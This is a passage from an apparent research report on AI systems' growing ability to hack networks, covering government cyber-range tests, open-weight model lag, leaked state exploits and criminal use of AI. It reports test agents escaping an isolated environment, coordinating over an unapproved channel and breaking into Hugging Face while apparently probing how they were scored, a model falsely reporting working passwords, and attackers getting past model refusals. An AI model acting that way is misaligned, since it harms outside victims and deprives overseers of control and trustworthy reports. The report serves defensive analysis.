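If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, which multiplies the length of task by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which gives 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. The gap widens quickly:

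| Starting from 16 minutes | 8-month doubling | 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 45 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| After two years | 2 hours 8 minutes | Just over 9 hours |

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well above even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. With a doubling every 4.7 months, getting from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over six months after it released Sonnet 4.5.

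That comparison is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may already have been below the trend line and six tasks are a small sample, with few human timings. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Without the token limit, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The underlying trend seems more reliable. The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out, and results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

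Exercises like these cover only some of the skills an intrusion needs, and AISI does not use its ranges to calculate the trend. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do eight hours of an expert's work inside a company. But by May, AISI's existing tests had become too easy for the best models, and it was already building harder ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route, so nobody could be sure beforehand that a way through existed.

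The models' objective was administrative control of the part of the network that holds the research. AISI told them nothing else. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median time and cost:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
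| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what an attacker could expect, though the fastest run featured more in headlines.

All three models come from OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, within a few months OpenAI's models went from failing every time to succeeding every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

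AISI also noted that the two Astra models formed theories about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This is close to the work of the analysts and developers Smeets describes in a state unit, and it is the ability that a gang with bought tools is most likely to lack.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it could still fail sometimes. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. All the runs were also on one network, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on others. But an attacker whose first attempt failed could pay for more. On RAND's scale of attackers, a single amateur has up to $1,000 for an operation, enough for about six attempts at the median price. Attempts can also run in parallel.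 AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and the 12 runs fit into four days only if several ran at the same time. An attacker who can run a model like this can also run copies of it, which lets a small gang do more work at once than its one good hacker could.

### The missing conditions

AISI switched off the refusals and other safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results show what Astra can do for someone who has it without restrictions. Whether criminals can get such a model is a separate question. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Open-weight models, which criminals can already run freely, are some months behind.

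A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first taking over the internet-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI says this amounted to starting with a foothold, so Zero Energy is much better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

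The network also differed from a typical company's because it was small, had no real users, and kept all its systems on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Real users make mistakes that an intruder can exploit. A bigger network offers more ways in but takes longer to search. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test on a real cloud system, in which the institute's engineers asked models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. The engineers wanted to improve their defences, though, and finding a weakness is easier than exploiting it while somebody is trying to stop you.

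In the Zero Energy simulation, one of Windows's stronger protections was off because it did not work well there, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. This may help explain why AISI's results seem to disagree with those of the security company Irregular. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two testers probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy was well designed and better defended than many companies, but with a major protection missing and an accidental way inside, it was easier to attack than a target with every protection in place.

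Some of the omissions made the models look weaker. AISI did not try to find the best agentic framework, allow an unlimited budget or put an experienced hacker in charge of the agent, and it calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The lack of an experienced hacker matters most for a mid-tier group, which already has competent people. Zero Energy shows what the models can do alone and does not measure uplift, which is how much AI improves what a person can do.

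AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared with AISI's results and told organisations that the risks they face had changed.

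### Stealth and lasting access

Zero Energy had software that automatically scanned for malicious programs, but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. AISI therefore could not test whether the models would stay hidden, keep their access for long or do damage on a live network.

These abilities distinguish an elite operation like one of TAO's, which may last for months or years. An intelligence agency that takes over a foreign ministry's network and loses access the next day has gained very little and has alerted the ministry. The agency needs to learn what is normal on the network, imitate it, and get back in after the ministry replaces machines and changes passwords.

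AI agents succeed by trying again after they fail, which makes it harder for them to stay hidden. A failed attempt on a cyber range uses only tokens, but each attempt in a monitored network may leave a trace. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting a defender, the chance of at least one alert is 63 percent. A patient human operator reduces the risk by taking fewer actions and knowing which ones to avoid.

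Irregular's results suggest that models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at attacking. AISI found GPT-6 Astra dramatically better at intrusion, but in Irregular's tests of individual skills it scored 52 percent at evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent for simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These tests come from one company, so they are limited evidence.

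*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report from March 2026, argues that AI systems able to automate months-long campaigns could arrive within years if progress continues at its past rate. The report came out before Mythos Preview and the two Astra models, so AI may be able to do the technical work sooner than it forecast. A months-long campaign also has to survive whatever the victim does in the meantime, and none of AISI's ranges has tested that.

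Many real networks are not well monitored, however, so a test range without defenders is less unrealistic than it sounds. In authorised tests, staff of CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, took control of the domain at two critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one of the two security teams noticed and contained the first intrusion. The testers were people, though, and presumably took care to stay quiet.

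A ransomware gang also needs far less stealth than TAO. It only has to stay hidden until it has copied or locked the files, because it then contacts the victim to demand a ransom. If a gang got its foothold at six on a Friday evening and its agent took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, the agent would finish before half past nine on Saturday morning. At many companies, nobody would look at the alerts until Monday. The lack of a stealth test therefore seriously weakens the argument that AI can replace a state's operators, but matters less to the argument that it can help criminals.

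### The espionage campaign of 2025

Evidence from real networks is harder to interpret, because the people who publish it rarely release enough detail for others to check. Anthropic reported the first major case in November 2025. It said that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and said that the attackers got into a small number of the targets.

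Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and then stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per operation, such as approving the move from studying a network to attacking it. Booz Allen describes the campaign as the first large one that AI conducted "almost entirely". If the estimate is right and the remaining work took people as long as before, each person could have run five to ten times as many operations.

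The true gain was probably smaller, because people had to spend time catching Claude's mistakes. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so operators had to check each reported success before relying on it. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security researchers doubted the report. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers, so outsiders could not confirm its account. It also did not explain how it had calculated the 80 to 90 percent, and doing that share of the actions does not mean doing the same share of the difficult work. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not doing anything new. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could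 get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Anthropic also first reported that the campaign made thousands of requests a second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several a second.

The criticisms weaken the percentage more than the main claim. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, which outsiders could not. It also had little to gain from admitting that its product had helped a foreign state spy, beyond some publicity for its model's abilities and its own vigilance. The tests from the following spring also fit the account fairly well. No model had yet completed The Last Ones in 2025, so it makes sense that people had to make the important decisions and that only a few of the 30 attacks succeeded.

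Later campaigns suggest that attackers found the approach worth repeating. Booz Allen cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described break-ins in which attackers used an agentic framework that anyone can download.

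### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen says the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities on the way and completed every stage of the attack on a working commercial network.

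METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had been communicating through a message board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored, and they do not seem to have been seeking the answers.

The Hugging Face break-in is the best public evidence that results from simulated networks carry over to real ones. The company had real users and real systems, and no tester had arranged a weak route into it. The agents also worked without the human decisions that Anthropic described in the 2025 campaign. OpenAI has said that Astra, then unreleased, was not involved, so the break-in did not depend on either of the models that later solved Zero Energy.

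A criminal group could not easily reproduce these conditions. Seven hundred agents working at once use a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI was supplying. The agents also did not need to get anything valuable out of the break-in, whereas a gang has to reach files that a victim will pay for. The number of agents may have made up for a low success rate, since only one has to find a way in before it can tell the rest. If so, the case is weaker evidence than Zero Energy of how skilled a single agent is, but stronger evidence of what happens when hundreds of agents can share what they learn.

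## How state-level capability reaches criminals

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models and computers. A mid-tier criminal group has neither, and it has nobody like TAO's exploit developers. But states and AI companies do not always keep what they build to themselves. In 2016 and 2017 somebody published a large collection of the NSA's hacking tools, and in 2025 thieves got hold of iPhone exploits that spies had already used. Criminals can also use AI models through an account or by downloading them, though a model gives them something different from a stolen exploit.

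### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

On 13 August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the "Equation Group", security researchers' name for a team widely thought to belong to the NSA. Several researchers have tied that team to TAO. Outsiders still do not know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. Harold Martin, a contractor who worked with TAO from 2012 to 2015, later received a nine-year sentence for keeping secret defence material. But the group kept posting while he was in custody, and it is unclear whether any of its tools came from him.

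The most damaging release, on 14 April 2017, included EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. EternalBlue could take over a machine across a network without a password or any mistake by the user, so a program using it could spread by itself. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, and some people suspect that the NSA had warned the company.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch | Days after the leak |
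|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues the patch | 0 | – |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 0 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins | 59 | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins | 105 | 74 |

Within two weeks of the leak, attackers had used the published tools to infect more than 200,000 machines. WannaCry then encrypted files on a similar number of machines in about 150 countries in a few days, and its operators demanded $300 or more for each computer. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts and cost the service an estimated £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion, but the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms.

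NotPetya did more harm. The attackers first spread it through Ukrainian accounting software, and it then moved through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine, using EternalBlue among other methods. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk alone lost between $250 million and $300 million.

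In WannaCry and NotPetya, one state used another state's exploit, so although both attacks resemble crime, neither shows what criminals can do with a state's tools. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links NotPetya to Russia, as the American and British governments do.

Criminals used EternalBlue more quietly. Some were already using it before WannaCry to install Adylkuzz, a program that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers. By early 2018 another mining network, Smominru, had infected more than half a million Windows machines and earned its operators roughly $3 million. The gang behind TrickBot, which had close ties to Conti, also added leaked NSA exploits to its malware to help it spread from the first infected machine to others. Without the leaked exploits, a gang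 would have needed skilled people for much of that work.

The leak gave these groups two of the five things on Smeets's list, exploits and a toolset, but not the people who had made them. A gang that relied on EternalBlue could not develop a replacement when unpatched machines became scarce. It had to wait for another leak, buy a new exploit or go back to stolen passwords.

The 31 days between Microsoft's patch and the Shadow Brokers' leak of EternalBlue would probably protect fewer organisations today. In March 2017 very few people could have written a reliable exploit from the patch, so most criminals had to wait for the leak. In 2026 language models produced exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. It is uncertain whether a model could have reproduced EternalBlue that quickly, since Claude Mythos Preview managed a comparable attack on FreeBSD but not on Linux.

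### The resale of Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an exploit kit that reached criminals without a public leak. Its 23 exploits combine into five complete ways of taking over an iPhone, covering iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Some of the exploits rely on previously unpublished techniques.

Google saw three kinds of user deploy the kit within a year. In February 2025, it captured parts of the kit that a customer of a company selling surveillance tools was using. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed the kit on many Ukrainian websites and set it to attack only selected visitors from one area. At the end of the year, a financially motivated group operating from China put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone, regardless of location. The group left a developer's version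 exposed, which is how Google learned the kit's name.

The thieves' software searched the phones for bank details and cryptocurrency wallets. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that criminals have used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices. Google noticed that some comments in the thieves' code read as if a language model had written them. If so, the group used AI to write the software that searches the phones, a much easier job than writing the exploits, which it took from specialists.

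The newest of Coruna's five attacks got into the phone through a flaw that Apple had fixed on 22 January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit and almost two years before the criminals used it. So the criminals were relying on people who had not updated their phones.

Google saw who used the kit but says it is unclear how the kit passed from one user to the next. Google suggests there is an active market in second-hand exploits.

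The kit's origin is also uncertain. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, told a webinar that a state had very likely developed Coruna, and called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". The explanatory notes in the code are in native-level English, which is consistent with an author from the United States or several of its allies. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, compared the code with exploits from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it discovered in 2023 on the iPhones of dozens of its own employees. Russian officials blamed the NSA for that campaign. Kaspersky concluded that the same author had written both sets of kernel exploits, and that Coruna was an updated version of the Triangulation framework. The comparison is good evidence of a shared author but does not show who that author is.

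Kaspersky's analysis also helps to date the transfer. The original developers were still updating the code for phones and system versions that Apple released in late 2023. If they wrote all of the code, the transfer took place no earlier than late 2023, and this copy had reached the surveillance company's customer by February 2025.

Smalley ties Coruna directly to Peter Williams, a former executive at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for the American defence contractor L3Harris. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The tools were meant only for the US government and selected allies. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the US Treasury as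 saying that the broker then sold them to "at least one unauthorized user". But the Department of Justice does not mention Coruna, and eight components are far fewer than Coruna's 23 exploits, although one component might contain several. The public record establishes only that Williams is a plausible source for at least part of the kit.

His prices help explain why mid-tier groups get such tools late. A single component, at up to $500,000, could use up half the budget that RAND's scale gives a crime syndicate for a whole operation. A kit that no longer works on current phones should be much cheaper, though the price the thieves paid is not public. The thieves could also make money from victims the earlier users had ignored, because they could rob anyone with an out-of-date phone, whereas a spy needs the phone of a particular official, who may well have updated it.

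A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, spread even more widely. CyberScoop reports that researchers announced in March 2026 that it had been used against people in Ukraine, and Google also found targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Malaysia. Within about a week of the announcement, a version was on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where anyone could download it.

By November iVerify was attributing about three-quarters of the iPhone spyware it detected to criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. It found 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans, so the criminals' share was about 0.8 per 1,000. People who scan their phones may be more worried than most, and iVerify sells protection against this threat, so the rate for all iPhones could be quite different. The evidence for a shift toward criminal attackers is stronger, because both kits were new to the market and the criminal campaigns are well documented.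 *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) adds that iVerify found no Coruna or DarkSword infection on a phone whose owner had received one of Apple's spyware warnings. iVerify suspects that Apple concentrates too much on states and well-known spyware companies.

### Closed models and the underground market

The strongest released models are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private and customers can use the models only through the developers' monitored services. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service.

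A criminal who cannot keep an account can buy access to someone else's. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported in July 2026 that underground markets were selling "jailbroken" frontier models, which are leading models whose restrictions the sellers have bypassed, along with the sellers' own models and AI hacking services. Unless someone has stolen a closed model's parameters, a seller can sell only access to it, and the requests still go to the developer.

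Reselling therefore weakens the developer's controls without removing them. The developer can still read the requests and close the account, but the account may be in the name of the seller or of a customer whose login was stolen. A ban interrupts the work and the seller loses an account, but the buyer can go to another seller. Identity checks also stop working if the person who passed the check is not the one making the requests.

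Buyers of underground AI services also cannot easily tell which model they are using. A seller can advertise a special criminal model but pass the requests to an ordinary commercial one. Sellers can take the money without providing the service, or copy whatever the buyer sends, including data about victims. A group that has income but no AI specialist may still find a ready-made service worth the risk.

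Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models take a lot of expertise and computing power to run. If that is right, the leading AI companies could still see and interrupt much of the criminal use of AI in mid-2026. But analysts like Walton may underestimate private use, because a model on a criminal's own computer leaves no record with those companies.

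Packaged agentic frameworks supply software that a group would otherwise have to write. Some, such as ARTEX, are legitimate tools for testing a company's defences. A Chinese state-backed group turned ARTEX against real targets in 2026. A framework still needs a model. The developer's controls apply if that model is closed, but a group can avoid them by running an open-weight model on private machines.

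| What a criminal obtains | What it supplies | Controls that can still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a closed model | The strongest released models | Refusals, monitoring, account bans, withdrawal of the model |
| Resold access to a closed model | The same models, through a seller | The same, but the buyer can change sellers after a ban |
| An underground AI service | A ready-made tool of uncertain quality | The developer's controls if a closed model is behind it; police action against the seller |
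| An open-weight model | Private use of a model some months behind the best | Limits built in before release, which users can often remove; controls by a hosting company, if the criminal rents computers |
| A packaged agentic framework | Planning and tools for a model to use | Removal from download sites, which leaves existing copies; any controls on the model it uses |

### Open-weight models

The further open-weight models are behind closed ones, the more capability a criminal gives up by choosing an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

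The comparison uses both narrow tasks and whole intrusions. The narrow tasks test single skills, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. AISI used 70 of them: 18 suit a technical person without much security experience, eight need an expert with at least ten years of security experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The whole intrusions took place on AISI's cyber ranges and included ten runs per model on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each.

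| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

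AISI sums this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it found in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the range than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, a cyber range, until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. A better agentic framework or an experienced person could help criminals with the second problem. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. But a gang needs to complete an intrusion, so the longer lag on ranges is probably the better guide to what it could do with an open model working alone.

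A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the best one can handle tasks about 55 percent as long (1/2^(4/4.7)), and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 percent as long. The difference can be much larger after a sudden jump by the closed models. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, Mythos Preview had already completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones.

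The open models were cheaper to run. AISI used each developer's advertised rates to calculate the price of a 100-million-token run on a range. The last column shows how many complete runs could be bought with $1,000, the budget of a single amateur on RAND's scale.

| Model | Cost of one run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 |

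A low price per token doesn't save money if the model needs many more tokens or never finishes, so AISI also compared the costs of narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about one forty-fifth as much. V4-Pro therefore saves money on work it can do reliably, but a gang could buy 840 runs of a whole intrusion and have the model get stuck every time.

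These prices are for using the developer's own service, which, like any other, can monitor and ban customers. A gang that wants privacy has to run the model itself, and the largest open-weight models need several expensive processors. The gang can rent these, but the hosting company may notice and shut it down. The operator of the automated exploit system that Google found in November was running some models on private hardware, so at least one attacker thought it was worth the trouble.

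Safeguards hardly affected AISI's tests of the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this did not stop the testers. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone with the parameters can often undo that training. AISI points out that openness also has benefits. For example, a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to another company, and researchers can study how the model works.

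### The projection for 2027

The NCSC expects that open-weight models will likely match the two Astra models' success on Zero Energy during 2027.

The measured lags also suggest 2027. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If an open model takes four to seven months to match the result, it would do so between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A ten-month lag, the longest from AISI's 2025 tests, would move the date to mid-September. The lag would have to exceed 13 months for the match to come after 2027. These dates are approximate because AISI measures lags between releases, not from the date of a test.

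But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, just before the jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so its developer achieved a four-month lag without having to reproduce that jump. Open developers could take much longer if the jump depended on far more computing power or on a training method that closed companies have kept secret. They could also take less time, since they now know such a model is possible and can learn from whatever becomes public about it.

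Mythos Preview allows an earlier check on the projection for 2027. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would have put an equally capable open model between early August and early November, somewhat earlier than Anthropic's researchers forecast in May. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same tasks once Moonshot released the model's parameters, which it had said it would do at the end of July. If K3 completed The Last Ones, this would suggest that open developers can reproduce a jump in capability about as quickly as they matched the earlier, steadier progress. If it got only about as far as GLM-5.2, the 2027 projection would look less secure.

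Open developers might also decide not to publish their best models. The lag measures how quickly they have caught up in the past, not their willingness to release the result. A government worried about attacks on its own companies might restrict such releases, or a developer might want to charge for access. But a single release by a capable developer would be enough for the projection to come true.

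An open model can be useful to criminals without being as reliable as Astra. If it succeeded in one attempt in ten on a network like Zero Energy, ten independent attempts would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 22 would give 90 percent. Each extra attempt may alert the victim, and attempts by the same model may all fail at the same point. But against a company that ignores its alerts, a cheap, unreliable model could be good enough some time before any open model repeats Astra's result.

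AISI describes the lag between a new model and a comparable open model as time for defenders to prepare. Restricted releases use this time by giving defenders the new model first. With a lag of four to seven months, an organisation that reviews its security once a year may not complete a review before the open model appears.

### Exploits expire, skills do not

An exploit loses value as people install the patch. In Britain's example from 2023, about a tenth of the mail servers counted were still unpatched roughly four months after Microsoft issued its fix. If customers had continued at that rate, one server in 100 would have remained vulnerable after eight months and one in 1,000 after a year. In practice, patching slows down because the remaining machines tend to be ones nobody looks after. That is how EternalBlue kept working for years and Coruna could still infect thousands of phones almost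 two years after Apple's fix. The number of possible victims still shrinks, and well-run companies are increasingly unlikely to be among them.

Someone who downloads a model can use it on this month's patches and then on next month's, because its usefulness does not depend on any single flaw. Microsoft could protect its customers from EternalBlue with one update, but a developer cannot recall downloaded copies of a model or update them to remove a general ability to write exploits. If testers discover a dangerous skill after the release, it is too late to withhold it.

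The model loses some of its advantage over time. Its skill stays the same while defenders get better models, which they can use to find and fix the flaws it would have found. Some of its product knowledge also goes out of date, although it can read about new products. A model from 2026 may therefore achieve little against a well-defended company in 2029. It would remain useful against organisations that have not improved their defences, and criminals already prefer these targets.

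Criminals can also combine a stolen toolkit with an AI model. Coruna's original developers kept it working by replacing exploits as Apple fixed the flaws, but the thieves received a copy that covered nothing after December 2023. Google warns that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can adapt them to newly discovered flaws. In 2025, adapting them would have required a specialist in iPhone exploits, whom a mid-tier group is unlikely to employ. A model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview could do some of the specialist's work, using the old toolkit's well-made exploits as examples.

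## What criminals have done with AI hacking tools

Criminals first used language models mostly for help with writing. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes leaked chats in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed how to draft phishing messages with ChatGPT. Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. From the summer of 2025, a few criminals also used AI agents to carry out part of a break-in.

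Most of the evidence comes from AI companies that caught a customer misusing a model, or from investigators who found an attacker's server open to the internet. A careful criminal who runs a private model is unlikely to appear in either source, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless criminals and users of Claude and ChatGPT.

### Data extortion with Claude Code

In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal did not encrypt anything, but threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid ransoms of about $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin.

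Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped the operator get further into the victims' networks. It also did work that gangs normally leave to people, going through the stolen files, estimating from financial records how much each victim could pay, and writing ransom notes to match. The operator let it make some decisions, such as which data to take.

The operator still chose the type of crime, told Claude Code how to carry it out and presumably handled the victims' money. The case suggests that one skilled person can now do a small team's work, since Anthropic thought that such an operation would otherwise have needed several people. It does not show what a beginner can do, because Anthropic called the operator sophisticated.

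Anthropic did not name the victims or say how many paid. Two payments of the lowest amount demanded would have brought in $150,000, several times what an ordinary Conti employee earned in a year, but perhaps nobody paid. Anthropic could read the operator's requests to Claude but could see much less of what happened to the victims afterwards.

### Nine Mexican government agencies

A single operator, whom CSIS describes as capable, used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in late 2025 and early 2026. The tools surveyed hundreds of servers and made it faster to try exploits and correct the ones that failed.

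Claude Code at first refused to help with reconnaissance, but forty minutes later the operator had got around the refusal and the attack was under way. The safeguards might have stopped someone less persistent.

The Mexican operator directed every stage, whereas in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people stepped in at only a few important decisions per operation. CSIS considers the Mexican case more representative because the group behind the espionage campaign was probably state-sponsored.

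CSIS also thinks the operator achieved far more than would have been possible without AI. That is plausible, but it is a judgement, because nobody can compare the attack with what the same person would have done unaided. It would help to know how well the agencies had protected themselves. Government networks can be as neglected as a small company's, and breaching nine networks is a much smaller achievement if they were poorly protected.

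Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the breach, said the attacker had taken about 150 gigabytes of data, but some of the institutions it named said they had found no sign of an intrusion. CSIS gives no motive, so the attack may not have been a crime for profit.

### FortiGate firewalls

In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported the clearest case of a low-skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 devices a day. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

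The attacker got into the firewalls without exploiting a flaw in them, because their owners had left the management pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step. The attacker used commercial AI services to help plan the operation and write the programs that tried the passwords and organised the results. In several organisations, the attacker then took the database of everyone's login details and looked for the backup systems. Ransomware gangs often destroy backups first so that victims cannot restore their files, and Amazon thought this attacker might have been preparing to do the same.

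Amazon judged the attacker's own technical ability to be limited. The attacker mostly failed when trying to exploit software flaws, and gave up on well-defended networks to go after easier ones. TAO has to get into the target it is given, so it can't switch to an easier one. AI allowed this attacker to rob many more careless organisations, but there is no sign that it helped with careful ones.

The 600 devices do not amount to 600 ransom victims, because some organisations own several firewalls and Amazon saw the attacker go deeper into only some of the networks. Still, the evidence is unusually direct, because the attacker left plans, programs and victims' data on a server that Amazon could read.

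### The release and withdrawal of ARTEX

Each of these operators had to work out how to use a general-purpose AI service for hacking. ARTEX, an agentic framework intended for testing a company's defences, did much of this work for them.

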